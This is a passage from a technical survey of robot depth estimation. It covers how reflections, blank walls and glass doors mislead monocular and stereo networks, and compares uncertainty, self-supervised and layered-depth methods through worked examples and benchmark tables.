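A polished floor reflects less strongly than a mirror. During training, the floor's own pattern pulls the depth estimate toward the true value, but a bright reflection can outweigh it. *3D Distillation* (Shi, Dikov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the geometry with a lamp whose reflection appears as a distant virtual object below the surface. The loss is lowest when the network estimates the depth of that virtual object.

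Suppose the robot's camera is 0.5 m above the floor and a ceiling lamp is 2.5 m above it, 9 m ahead. The lamp's virtual image is 2.5 m below the floor. The line from the camera to this image crosses the floor after a sixth of its length, so the highlight appears on the floor 1.5 m ahead, although its virtual depth is 9 m. When the robot drives forward 10 cm, the highlight slides about 8 cm forward along the floor. The floor itself does not move, so its true depth cannot match the highlight between the two frames.

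A network that learns from such frames puts a deep hole in the floor wherever it sees a highlight, which researchers call the "black-hole effect". A robot may mistake this hole for a drop and stop unnecessarily, or mistake a similar hole in a glossy cabinet door for free space. *Depth360* (2021) countered the problem on floors by including the robot's footprint and path in its loss, since a robot can only have driven over solid ground.

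### Eleven uncertainty estimates on KITTI

Even if the network returns 4.5 m, a high uncertainty could still stop the robot. Poggi and colleagues compared eleven ways of estimating uncertainty for Monodepth2. Seven are single methods:

- Image flipping runs the network on the image and on its left-right reversed copy. After reversing the second depth map back, it takes the difference between the two.
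- Dropout runs one network eight times with random connections switched off and measures the variance of the results.
- A bootstrapped ensemble does the same with eight networks, each trained on a random quarter of the data.
- A snapshot ensemble saves its eight networks at different points of a single training run.
- Learned reprojection gives the network a second output, u, and trains it to predict the photometric error F. The extra loss is 0.1 × |u − F|.
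- Log-likelihood also learns u from the photometric error, but through the loss F/u + log u.
- Self-teaching first trains a network in the usual way. This teacher's depth d_T then serves as the label for an identical student network, which outputs a depth μ and an uncertainty σ. The student's loss is |μ − d_T|/σ + log σ.

The other four combine one of the two ensembles with log-likelihood or self-teaching.

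The test used KITTI, a collection of 61 driving scenes with laser measurements. The table gives AUSE for relative error, along with AURG, the area by which removing pixels in order of uncertainty beats removing them at random. A negative AURG means random removal worked better.

| Method | AUSE, video training | AURG, video training | AUSE, stereo training | AURG, stereo training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
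| Image flipping | 0.044 | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| Dropout | 0.065 | 0.000 | 0.103 | −0.029 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 0.059 | −0.001 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Learned reprojection | 0.051 | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| Self-teaching | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble with log-likelihood | 0.038 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
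| Bootstrapped ensemble with self-teaching | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.035 |

Disagreement within an ensemble predicted depth errors no better than chance when the networks were trained on video, but it worked well with stereo training, where AUSE halved. Poggi and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, which video leaves unknown. Networks trained separately on video can settle on different scales and then disagree even where they have the shape of the scene right.

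Log-likelihood has a related weakness in video training, where a high photometric error may come from a wrong camera motion as well as a wrong depth, and the predicted uncertainty u has to account for both. Self-teaching avoids this because its loss compares the student's depth directly with the teacher's. It also made the depth slightly more accurate, with a relative error of 0.087 compared with 0.090 for plain Monodepth2.

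### What these estimates could register at a mirror

The study did not test mirrors separately, but the formulas allow some predictions. Learned reprojection assumes that the photometric error is high where the depth is wrong. At the mirror, the network returns the wrong depth, 4.5 m, but the photometric error is only 0.01, so the network learns a u of 0.01 too. Log-likelihood leads to the same value because F/u + log u is lowest at u = F. Both methods would therefore mark the wrong depth as reliable. If the network returned the correct 1.5 m, they would push u towards 0.43, marking that depth as uncertain.

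Comparing the depths predicted for an image and its flipped copy should show little disagreement at the mirror. Monodepth2 is trained on randomly flipped images, so it learns to treat both versions alike, and a flipped reflection looks like another room. Dropout and ensembles may also show little disagreement, because the networks they compare are trained with the same loss and may all predict the wrong depth of 4.5 m.

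In self-teaching, the student's uncertainty depends on how consistent the teacher is. If the teacher always returns the virtual depth for mirrors, the student can copy it with low uncertainty. But suppose that on similar-looking mirrors the teacher returns 1.5 m half the time and 4.5 m the other half. Any student estimate between the two then differs from the teacher's by 1.5 m on average, and the loss is lowest at σ = 1.5 m. A robot with an uncertainty threshold of 0.2 m would reject that estimate. Marsal and colleagues later trained a student on a probability distribution from the teacher, which passes on the teacher's uncertainty. This would help at a mirror only if the teacher's uncertainty were high there.

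KITTI can hardly test these predictions, because its reference leaves out most of the relevant pixels. Uhrig, Schneider and colleagues (2017) made the improved laser reference that Poggi and colleagues used, and describe it in *Sparsity Invariant CNNs*. They combined 11 laser scans per image, computed a second depth map by conventional stereo matching, and deleted every laser point where the two differed strongly. They observed that this removes most errors on reflective and transparent surfaces, because laser and stereo depths rarely match there.

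Cleaning cut the share of outliers from 1.62% in raw laser scans to 0.31% in the reference, measured against hand-corrected depth maps. The reference covers 16.1% of pixels, and most of the gaps are unrelated to reflections, but a car window or shop front has a good chance of being left out of the score. If laser and stereo both measure the background through a window, the point stays in the reference with the wrong depth, and a network that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. The AUSE figures therefore describe how well the uncertainty ranks errors on ordinary surfaces.

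### Using disagreement to find highlights

Shi and colleagues used disagreement between networks to find reflections. Their method relies on highlights moving with the camera, so some frames of a video show the same patch of table or floor without one. They trained three different networks (Monodepth2, HR-Depth and MonoViT) on ScanNet, a set of indoor videos, and gave them the true camera positions to fix the scale. They then merged the depth maps of many frames into a 3D model of each room. The holes that highlights leave in the depth maps end up behind the true surface. When the program projects the model back into each image, the model's surface hides them.

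This projected depth is smoother than the original estimates and loses detail. The team therefore used it only at pixels where the standard deviation of the three networks' depths was at least 0.4, and kept the network's own estimate elsewhere. They then trained a new network using the combined depths as labels.

The team compared this rule with two others for deciding which pixels are reflective, using Monodepth2 and 439 images, all containing shiny surfaces. Disagreement between networks gave a relative error of 0.156. Checking whether depths from three views agree gave 0.163, and marking pixels whose estimate was more than 25% deeper than the 3D model gave 0.172. Using the networks' own estimates everywhere gave 0.192.

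So disagreement among the three networks was a useful sign of highlights, even though all three had trained on the same loss. Shi and colleagues explain that the three designs differ in how much fine detail they capture, so their depths at a highlight differ too. Having the true camera positions probably also helped, since ensembles did poorly on KITTI without a known scale. The view check has a more basic problem, because a clear reflection is consistent from view to view.

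This evidence is indirect because the team measured the accuracy of the final network and did not count how many reflective pixels the threshold found or missed. The team acknowledges that mirrors remain unsolved. A large, sharp reflection contains as much coarse structure as a real room, so differences in fine detail may not make the networks disagree. The ensemble only prepares the labels, so the robot would run a single network that gives no warning when its depth estimates are wrong.

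### Comparing views and removing reflections

Training an ensemble takes a lot of compute, and two studies from 2025 look for reflections without one. *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation Robust to Reflective Surface Leveraged by Triplet Mining* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that distant reflections shift little between frames. The method warps each of two frames to the other's viewpoint. It computes the usual photometric error, E⁺, and a second error, E⁻, between the two warped images, which show the scene from different positions. On an ordinary nearby surface, E⁻ should be much larger than E⁺ because the surface has shifted. A distant lamp's reflection hardly shifts, so E⁻ stays small. The method marks a pixel as reflective if E⁻ − E⁺ is below a margin, and changes the loss there so that a low E⁺ alone is no longer enough.

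The selection matters because applying the new loss to every pixel raised MonoViT's relative error on images without reflections from 0.140 to 0.168. With the selection, the error was 0.141.

*Intrinsic Image Decomposition for Robust Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation on Reflective Surfaces* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to split each image into a part that looks the same from every direction and a residual that changes with the viewpoint. If removing the residual greatly reduces the photometric error at a pixel, the method treats that pixel as reflective and leaves it out of the depth loss. *SHADeS* (2025) uses a related decomposition for endoscope images.

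The table compares relative errors on the ScanNet images with reflections. The last column gives Monodepth2's error on 1,012 images without reflections. In the two 2025 methods, "distillation" means training another network on a mix of depths from the new method and the ordinary method.

| Training method | Monodepth2 | HR-Depth | MonoViT | Monodepth2, no reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photometric loss alone | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.179 | 0.169 |
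| Self-teaching | 0.192 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 0.161 |
| 3D distillation | 0.156 | 0.153 | 0.126 | 0.159 |
| Triplet loss | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.168 |
| Triplet loss with distillation | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.130 | 0.157 |
| Decomposition | 0.158 | 0.160 | 0.139 | 0.174 |
| Decomposition with distillation | 0.148 | 0.150 | 0.129 | – |

Self-teaching helped little, which fits the prediction that a student network copies most of its teacher's mistakes on reflections. The methods designed for reflections cut the error by between 19% and 30% and largely removed the extra error that reflective scenes cause in Monodepth2. The triplet method with distillation took 27.3 hours to train, compared with 95.5 hours for 3D distillation, most of which was for the ensemble. The error figures are averages over whole images, however, and ScanNet's reference depth comes from a depth camera, which can also fail on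 shiny surfaces.

The gains were smaller on Booster. Monodepth2's relative error fell from 0.520 to 0.430 with the triplet loss and to 0.471 with decomposition. Part of the remaining error may come from the unfamiliar camera, because the networks had trained on ScanNet and the teams did not rescale the predicted depths.

The triplet study states that its method cannot handle transparent objects or mirrors, and the running example suggests why. The reflection in the mirror shifts by 18.7 px between frames. If it has a clear pattern, E⁻ is large and the program treats the pixel as an ordinary surface. Decomposition has a similar difficulty, since a sharp virtual image already matches well between views and removing it may not reduce the error. Both methods rely on reflections violating the photometric assumption, which a perfect flat mirror barely does.

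### Changing what the mirror reflects

A mirror's virtual image changes when the reflected objects move. In *GIFT*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept a camera fixed in front of mirrors and transparent objects and changed what these surfaces reflected or what stood behind them. In the running example, moving the reflected object from 1.5 m to 0.5 m behind the robot would move its virtual image from 4.5 m to 3.5 m, while the glass stays at 1.5 m. A network that estimates the depth of the virtual image would therefore give two depths, a metre apart, for the same glass.

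The team collected 3,268 such photographs in 353 groups and marked the mirrors and transparent objects by hand. They then fine-tuned three existing networks, which unlike Monodepth2 are general-purpose, to predict the same depth for those objects throughout each group. The fine-tuning needed no measured depth. On Booster's transparent and mirror pixels, it reduced root-mean-square error by 37.7% for Depth Anything V2 and by 18.2% for VGGT. Results for the third network, Metric3D V2, were mixed. The team rescaled each depth map to fit the reference before scoring it.

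Agreement alone does not guarantee a correct depth. A network that placed the mirror at 3 m in every photograph would satisfy the requirement, and so would one that returned a single depth for the whole image. To prevent the second outcome, Fan and colleagues also required the network to keep its original depths outside the marked regions. Inside those regions, the network must still infer the position of the glass from features that stay the same, such as the surrounding frame and wall. People supplied the locations of the mirrors, and the team used the contradictions to correct the networks but did not test them as a way of finding mirrors.

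## Blank walls and an audit of textureless failures

Unlike a mirror, a blank wall gives the cameras hardly any evidence of depth, correct or misleading, so a network has to infer the wall's depth in some other way.

### Why the matching cost is flat

Suppose a blank side wall is 2.5 m from the robot, so its disparity is 84/2.5 = 33.6 px. A simple stereo algorithm looks for this disparity by comparing a small patch of the left image with patches in the same row of the right image. One common matching cost for these comparisons is the sum of the absolute differences in brightness. If the wall has a brightness of 200 out of 255 and the patch is three pixels wide, every patch on the wall is 200, 200, 200. The cost is zero at every disparity, so the cost curve is flat.

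Real cameras add noise. Suppose it turns the left patch into 201, 199, 200:

| Disparity | Depth | Right patch with noise | Cost without noise | Cost with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 px | 3.50 m | 201, 199, 201 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 29 px | 2.90 m | 199, 200, 200 | 0 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |
| 34 px | 2.47 m | 200, 201, 199 | 0 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| 39 px | 2.15 m | 200, 199, 201 | 0 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
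| 44 px | 1.91 m | 200, 201, 200 | 0 | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 |

The algorithm picks 24 px and places the wall a metre too far away. The disparity closest to the truth happens to have the highest cost of the five, but another pair of images would have different noise, and the algorithm would probably pick a different disparity. On a poster with brightnesses of 80, 200 and 140, a wrong patch such as 200, 120, 90 would have a cost of 120 + 80 + 50 = 250, so noise of one or two levels could not hide the right match. The photometric loss that trains self-supervised networks is also flat on blank walls, because wrong patches there look almost the same as the right one.

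*CNN-based Cost Volume Analysis as Confidence Measure for Dense Matching* (Mehltretter and Heipke, 2019) describes a wide, flat minimum in the cost curve as typical of untextured areas and associates it with low confidence. Some confidence measures detect this flatness better than others. In the noisy example, the second-lowest local minimum is 2, at 39 px, so the peak ratio is 2/1 = 2, which makes the best match look fairly clear. The maximum margin, another measure that Poggi and colleagues tested, subtracts the two costs instead of dividing them, and here it is only 1, compared with almost 250 on the poster if the wrong patch above is the closest rival.

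Older software can use such a warning. The block matcher in OpenCV, a widely used vision library, has one threshold that filters out regions with little texture and another that rejects a match if the next best is nearly as good. It assigns no depth to the rejected pixels, leaving holes in the depth map. Neither threshold would help at the glass door, because the match there is clear.

### Smoothing over the gap

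Many algorithms fill blank areas by assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar depths. Semi-global matching (SGM), the basis of the Census-SGM algorithm in the earlier comparison, looks for the disparity map with the lowest total

E = Σ C(p, d_p) + Σ V(d_p, d_q).

C is the matching cost of pixel p at disparity d_p, and V is a penalty for each pair of neighbouring pixels p and q. The penalty is zero if their disparities are equal, P₁ if they differ by one pixel and P₂ if they differ by more. On a blank wall C hardly varies with disparity, so the result depends mainly on V. If the wall faces the cameras, V is lowest when the whole wall has a single disparity. A textured border such as a door frame can determine that disparity, and the result is then the correct plane.

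A slanted wall is harder. Suppose a wall recedes from 2 m to 3 m along one image row, so that its disparity falls from 42 px to 28 px in 14 steps of one pixel. Scharstein, Taniai and Sinha (2017), in *Semi-Global Stereo Matching with Surface Orientation Priors*, set P₁ to 100 and P₂ to 100 × (1 + 8e^(−|ΔI|/10)), where ΔI is the difference in brightness between the two neighbours. On an evenly lit wall, ΔI is close to zero and P₂ is about 900. The true surface therefore gets a total penalty of 14 × 100 = 1,400, while a flat panel at 2 m followed by a sudden jump to 3 m gets only 900, so smoothing biases the estimate towards the false jump.

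Scharstein and colleagues report that SGM breaks weakly textured slanted surfaces into patches that face the camera. To fix this, they first match the images at a lower resolution, fit planes to the result, and shift the penalties so that a surface parallel to the fitted plane incurs no penalty. This helps if the fitted planes slope the right way.

These invented patches usually show signs of being wrong. SGM adds up costs along eight directions through each pixel. On a textured surface, the disparity with the lowest cost tends to be the same in all eight directions, but on a blank slanted surface it often differs between them, and an uncertainty measure can use that disagreement. The false patches also tend to fail common consistency checks, which leaves holes in the disparity map.

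### Learned knowledge of scenes

Neural networks can also estimate depth in blank areas from what they have learned about rooms. *Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) extends RAFT-Stereo with depth maps from Depth Anything V2, a monocular model that can infer a wall from its surroundings. On Middlebury 2014, the share of pixels with a disparity error above 2 px fell from 11.15% to 6.96%. This average covers the whole image, so it does not show how much of the gain came from blank surfaces. *Generalization Evaluation of Deep Stereo Matching Methods for UAV-Based Forestry Applications* (2025) attributes similar networks' strong results in low-texture areas of another benchmark, ETH3D, to monocular cues. Booster would be a harder test because it includes very large untextured regions, but its material classes do not separate them from other opaque surfaces.

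*MLG-Stereo* (2026) examines its network's five worst results on Middlebury and finds many of the remaining errors at edges next to weakly textured areas. At these edges, a network has to infer how far the blank surface extends.

Learned knowledge can also lead a network to predict geometry that isn't there. Bartolomei and colleagues photographed 26 scenes with flat patterns that imitate transparent surfaces or holes in walls or floors. Depth Anything V2 had an average relative error of 53%, or 28% with a more robust way of adjusting its scale, compared with 5% for RAFT-Stereo. The combined network had an error of 3.5%, so the false monocular depth mostly didn't affect it. But these patterns have texture that stereo can match, while a blank wall provides little evidence for correcting a wrong guess.

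The surroundings of a surface also affect depth estimates. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected photographs of street art and other painted illusions and cropped out much of the surrounding scene. In one example, Depth Anything V2 correctly estimated a painted road as flat in the full image but predicted obstacles that weren't there when given only the painted part. A robot close to a blank wall also loses context, although the study did not test blank walls.

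### Warnings that stay inside the network

In a conventional algorithm, the cost curves are available to any program that estimates confidence. An end-to-end network, a single trained system that turns two images into a disparity map, usually does not output them. *Modeling Stereo-Confidence Out of the End-to-End Stereo-Matching Network* (Lee, Ka and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a recent trend and a reason to measure confidence from outside the network. *Learning the Distribution of Errors in Stereo Matching* (2023), which introduced SEDNet, notes that few other studies estimate disparity and confidence together.

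Some networks compute a confidence but use it only internally. Stereo Anywhere measures the entropy of its matching curves, which is highest when a curve is flat, and gives uncertain pixels less weight when it adjusts the scale of the monocular depth.

Lee and colleagues' method needs only the network's output. It shifts the right image sideways by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 px and runs the network each time. Each pixel's disparity should change by the same amount as the shift. Suppose the network returns 24 px for the blank wall every time, when it should return 22, 23, 24, 25 and 26 px. The differences add up to 6, and dividing by 4 gives an unreliability of 1.5. The confidence halves with each unit of unreliability, so it is about 0.35. On Middlebury 2014, this method scored 3.02 at ranking RAFT-Stereo's errors, against 3.47 for LAF-Net, a learned measure that uses the cost curves. Lower is better,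 and a perfect ranking scores 0.77.

The check detects inconsistency, so it can miss errors that are consistent. If a network infers the wall's depth from its edges, shifting the image also shifts the edges, and the inferred disparity may follow perfectly even if the plane is wrong. At the glass door, the disparity of the wall behind the pane would also follow every shift.

Sohrabipour, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST-Stereo*, similarly argue that the shape of a cost curve measures ambiguity rather than error. A strong but wrong match can look certain, and an ambiguous curve can still lead to the right answer. They instead trained their network to predict whether its disparity error exceeds the range of its next, finer search. The network uses the prediction to move that search.

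### An audit of failure labels

A monocular network does not compare patches, so it has no cost curve that could be used to detect a blank wall. It might also have less need for one, because it can infer the wall from context. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (Ali, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) examined missing texture and several other common explanations for the failures of such networks.

The audit covers eight monocular models on three sets of mostly indoor images: NYU Depth V2, DIODE and iBims-1. For each image, a program adjusts the scale and shift of the model's output to fit the measured depth. It marks every pixel that fails delta-1 and groups adjacent failures into regions of at least 25 pixels. It then labels each region "boundary", "thin object", "textureless", "reflection" or "poor lighting", or leaves it unlabeled.

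Except for poor lighting, which has a hand-set rule, each label has a small statistical model that turns up to three measurements into a probability p. The program divides p by a threshold for that label, and the label with the highest ratio wins if the ratio is at least 1. For "textureless", the formula is

p = σ(−2.83 − 0.63g + 0.27c − 0.52k),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and g, c and k measure brightness gradients, local contrast and corners in standard deviations from the average. The threshold is 0.10. If a region is one standard deviation below average on gradients and corners and has average contrast, p is σ(−1.68), or about 0.16. The ratio is 1.6, so the region can receive the label even though its estimated probability is only 16%.

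Depth Anything V2 Small failed on only 2.7% of pixels in the 654 NYU test images. The failed pixels formed 6,325 regions. The 468 regions labelled textureless contained 65.2% of the pixels in these regions, while the 3,015 boundary regions contained only 8.6%, so the average textureless region was about 49 times as large as the average boundary region. Textureless regions also contained the largest share of pixels for all eight models on NYU and DIODE.

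If the program's labels are right, these figures suggest that blank surfaces cause most of the damage. Ali and colleagues first compared the labels with annotations of the objects in each image, using AUROC, the probability that a region with the relevant annotation gets a higher score than a region without it (0.5 is chance). They also asked five people, who did not see the labels, to choose the main cause of failure in 300 regions. In the table, precision is the share of labelled regions where the raters' consensus agreed with the label, and the base rate is how often the consensus chose that cause overall.

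| Label | AUROC, NYU | AUROC, Hypersim | AUROC, iBims-1 | Precision against raters | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Thin object | 0.73 | 0.81 | – | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Textureless | 0.58 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Reflection | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The label "textureless" agreed with the annotations at close to the chance rate on NYU and exactly at the chance rate on Hypersim, a set of computer-generated images. The labels as a whole agreed with the raters no better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.05 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), although "textureless" was the only label that clearly beat its base rate.

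The annotations may explain this conflict. They do not record texture, so Ali and colleagues counted a region as textureless if walls and ceilings made up at least 30% of it. They call this a coarse proxy, since it includes a wall covered in posters but excludes a plain table. The raters' judgments are also weak evidence. The raters often disagreed with one another, three of them were authors, and the two outsiders spent only about four seconds on each region. They could see whether a region was blank, but not whether its blankness had caused the error.

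### The reflection label

The reflection label looks reliable on NYU and iBims-1 but fails on Hypersim, where the program applied it to none of 3,279 regions. The label gives the most weight to the share of missing sensor readings nearby, and Hypersim's computer-generated depth has no missing readings. On iBims-1, that share alone scored 0.83, slightly more than the full label model. The label therefore seems to detect places where the depth sensor failed, which often but not always contain reflective surfaces.

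The model for this label also favours regions where the network's depth is smaller than the reference depth. If a network correctly returned 1.5 m at the glass door but the sensor had recorded the wall at 4.5 m, the prediction would fail delta-1 and the audit could label the region a reflection failure. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the reference may be wrong on mirrors and windows.

Reflections appear to cause errors. When the team removed shiny highlights and other non-diffuse light from the Hypersim images, depth estimates improved more in regions that had contained more of that light, though the correlation was modest (−0.26).

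### Testing missing texture as a cause

If missing texture causes an error, adding texture should reduce it. Ali and colleagues added texture to 120 textureless regions and to 120 control regions of similar size, depth and initial error, then ran Depth Anything V2 Small again. Relative error fell by 0.018 in the textureless regions and by 0.033 in the controls. The fall was 0.014 larger in the controls, but the 95% interval for this difference runs from −0.019 to +0.050, so the test cannot distinguish a small benefit from none. Artificial texture may also give a monocular network no useful information about depth.

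The team then fine-tuned the model with extra weight on textureless regions, so that these regions made up 20% of the training loss. As a control, they placed the same region outlines on other images.

| Training | Relative error on walls and ceilings |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.0474 |
| Fine-tuning with no extra weight | 0.0437 |
| Extra weight on randomly placed regions | 0.0441 |
| Extra weight on textureless regions | 0.0480 |

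The extra weight cancelled the benefit of fine-tuning. With shares of 5% and 10%, the results did not differ reliably from the controls. This is weak evidence about the cause of the errors, because extra weight on boundary regions, or on all failing regions together, also produced a worse model than ordinary fine-tuning did.

For Depth Anything V2 Small on NYU, wall and ceiling pixels failed 0.44 times as often as other annotated pixels. A surface that rarely fails can still account for many errors if it covers much of the image. If walls and ceilings filled 60% of an image, they would contain about 40% of its failing pixels even at that lower rate. The 65.2% figure therefore doesn't show that blank surfaces are more likely than others to get a wrong depth, and the lower failure rate on walls and ceilings is evidence against that.

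Distance could also account for some of the large smooth failures. The audit fits most models' outputs to the inverse of depth, where the same error produces a larger depth error farther away. Underestimating inverse depth by 0.03 per metre turns 2 m into 2.13 m, which passes delta-1, but turns 7 m into 8.9 m, which fails. A distant wall might fail for this reason but be labelled "textureless" because it is plain.

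A more direct test would be to photograph the same wall bare and then with a pattern projected onto it, which would change the texture but not the distance or the room. Recording each network's uncertainty, which the audit did not measure, would also show whether it is high when the depth estimates for blank walls are wrong.

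## Two correct depths on one line of sight

A blank wall has one correct depth, even if the image contains little evidence of it, but a camera ray through a glass door meets two visible surfaces. A network that returns 4.5 m there has arguably made no error. *One Scene, Two Depths* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when a ray passes through glass, the labelled depth is a convention that depends on how people made the dataset. A score based on that label counts the depth of the other visible surface as a mistake.

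The objection is fair, but a robot about to drive forward still needs the depth of the first physical surface. Wen and Deng (2026) add in *SeeGroup* that a robot among glass doors can also use the depth of the second surface, since it has to see the space beyond the glass to plan a route. A robot reaching into a jar for a sweet needs both depths. If the front of the jar is 40 cm away and the sweet is 45 cm away, the robot needs the first depth to avoid hitting the jar with its gripper and the second to find the sweet.

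Some estimates are wrong for every task, such as a depth of 3 m at the glass door, which matches neither the pane nor the wall. The objection also doesn't apply to mirrors, because no physical surface exists where the virtual image appears.

### Depth order on several layers

In *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass*, Wen, Zuo and colleagues (2025) introduced LayeredDepth, the first dataset with depth labels for several surfaces at one pixel. A new layer begins wherever the camera ray passes from one medium into another. At the glass door, layer 1 is the front of the pane, layer 2 is its back and layer 3 is the wall. The two sides of a pane are at nearly the same depth, so the team reports results only for odd-numbered layers.

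The real part of the dataset contains 1,500 photographs of glass, plastic, liquid and ice in homes, shops, laboratories and streets. The team could not measure the depth of every layer accurately, so the labels give only the order of points from near to far. Team members drew lines along which depth steadily increases, marked other points in front of or behind them, and noted each point's layer. From these marks they sampled 1.7 million pairs of points, 4.2 million triplets and 4.2 million quadruplets.

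The quadruplet score is the share of four-point sets in which a network puts all four points in the right order. In the running example, one such set has points on the floor (1 m), the pane (1.5 m), the poster (2 m) and the side wall (2.5 m). A network that places the pane at 4.5 m and the other three points correctly still orders four of the six pairs correctly, but it fails the quadruplet. Random guessing would succeed about 4% of the time (1 in 24).

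For training, the team built a generator on top of Infinigen Indoors, a program that creates random furnished rooms. The generator turns random objects, or parts of them, into glass and other transparent materials. It then follows each simulated ray through the scene and records a depth at every surface. The team switched off reflections for this step, so the labels contain no virtual images. The dataset has 15,300 images.

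Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Metric3D V2, a monocular network, on the layer 1 depths of these synthetic images. Its quadruplet score on layer 1 of the real photographs rose from 55.14% to 75.20%. The best score without fine-tuning was 70.43%, for Depth Anything V2. The fine-tuning used no measured depths of real glass. The score measures only whether depths are in the correct order, so a network that placed the pane at 1.9 m would pass the quadruplet above, even though a robot relying on that depth would hit the door.

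The team also tested which layer existing networks return, using 500 synthetic images with exact depths. They scored each network's depth on transparent objects against the first layer, the last layer and the layer closest to the estimate. After rescaling, the network Depth Pro passed delta-1 on 73% of these pixels for the first layer, 58% for the last and 88% for the closest. Roughly 15% of the pixels therefore matched a deeper surface but not the first, and 12% matched no surface at all. Wen and colleagues conclude that such networks fluctuate between layers on transparent objects. The rise to 88% would not prove this alone, because choosing the closest layer can never lower a score, but their example images also show blurred mixtures of two layers.

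### Which surface a network returns

Xu and colleagues tested this preference on real photographs. Their benchmark, MD-3k, has 3,161 images from a glass-detection dataset. For one pair of points in each image, labels record which point is nearer if the glass counts as the surface, and which is nearer if one looks through it. The two answers conflict in 1,378 pairs. The pane and the poster would be such a pair, because the pane is nearer than the poster but the wall behind the pane is farther away than the poster. Any depth map that orders the points in one of these pairs matches the answer for either the glass or the surface behind it, but not both.

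| Network (largest version where there are several) | Agrees with the glass | Agrees with the background |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V1 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| DPT | 10.2% | 89.8% |
| ZoeDepth | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| Depth Anything V2, tuned for outdoor scenes | 36.2% | 63.8% |
| Marigold | 39.6% | 60.4% |
| Depth Anything V2 | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Depth Pro | 67.6% | 32.4% |
| Depth Anything V2, tuned for indoor scenes | 69.6% | 30.4% |

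When both surfaces give the same order, every network in the table scores at least 94%, so the networks have no general difficulty ordering points. When the orders conflict, the networks differ widely in how often they return each surface, and none reliably returns the glass. The small version of Depth Anything V2 matched the glass's order in only 52.0% of the conflicting pairs, close to chance. ZoeDepth's strong bias toward the background may explain part of its low score in the Booster contests, where the labels record only the nearest surface.

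Xu and colleagues attribute these preferences to the training data. An ultrasound sensor can return the distance to the glass where a laser scanner measures the scene behind it, and the labels of computer-generated images depend on where the rendering program ends each ray. A network trained on a mixture of these sources learns the convention its labels tend to follow for each kind of scene. The clearest comparison is between the indoor and outdoor versions of Depth Anything V2, which share a design and differ mainly in their final training data, but indoor and outdoor images differ in more than their labels. Metric3D V2 provides more direct evidence that labels matter, because fine-tuning it only on nearest-surface depths made it much better at ordering points on the nearest surface. Fine-tuning a second copy on the depths of the farthest surface in the same images would have isolated the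 effect of the labels.

The preference is not always fixed. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced each pixel with the sum of its four neighbours minus four times its own value, which keeps edges and suppresses smooth areas. They ran the same networks on the altered images, and Depth Anything V2's agreement with the background rose from 34.7% to 84.1% of the conflicting pairs. Together, its depth maps from the original and altered images ordered both surfaces correctly in 52.2% of these pairs. Two random guesses would be right in 25%, and a single map cannot order both surfaces correctly. The network can evidently extract information about a surface that its ordinary depth map omits.

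A robot could not rely on this method yet. The method needs labelled images to work out which map shows which surface, and it barely changes the output of some networks, including Depth Anything V1. It also makes depth estimates less accurate on ordinary scenes.

### Several depths with weights

A network can instead be designed to give several depths for each pixel. Bian, Xu and Gao (2026), in *Modeling Depth Ambiguity*, use a mixture, in which each component k has a depth D_k, a spread b_k and a weight π_k. The weights add up to 1, and the probability density at depth D is

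p(D) = Σ_k π_k × e^(−|D − D_k|/b_k) / (2b_k).

Training raises this density at the labelled depth. Suppose one component is at 1.5 m and another at 4.5 m, both with a spread of 0.1 m, and the label is 1.5 m. At that depth, the density of the second component is e⁻³⁰ of its peak, so the label hardly moves it, and training shifts weight to the first component. If 40% of the labels on similar-looking panes give the depth of the glass and 60% the depth of the background, the loss is lowest at weights of 0.4 and 0.6. With a single predicted variance, the model could only widen it to cover both depths. The weights reflect how people labelled the data, which may differ from the probability that a pane is there.

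With these weights at the glass door, the outcome depends on what the robot's planner receives:

| Passed to the planner | Depth | Apparent driving time at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 3.3 m | 6.6 s |
| Heavier mode | 4.5 m | 9 s |
| Both modes with their weights | 1.5 m (40%) and 4.5 m (60%) | 3 s if the nearer surface is real, otherwise 9 s |

The mean lies in empty space, 1.8 m behind the pane. The standard deviation of the whole mixture is about 1.5 m, which exceeds the robot's 0.2 m threshold, so a robot that received both values would reject the depth. But it still couldn't determine where to stop. If it subtracted one standard deviation from the mean as a safety margin, it would get a depth of 1.8 m, which is also behind the glass.

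Using the heavier mode is more dangerous if the planner receives only that mode's spread. A depth of 4.5 m with a spread of 0.1 m passes the threshold, so the planner accepts a confident error even though the network gave the pane a weight of 40%.

A planner given both modes can treat the weight w of the nearer one as the probability of a pane. It should stop if w times the harm from a collision exceeds (1 − w) times the harm from an unnecessary stop. If a collision is 100 times as harmful, the robot should stop whenever w is above about 1%. Small weights can therefore determine whether the robot stops, so they need to be accurate: a surface with a weight of 0.02 should be there about 2% of the time.

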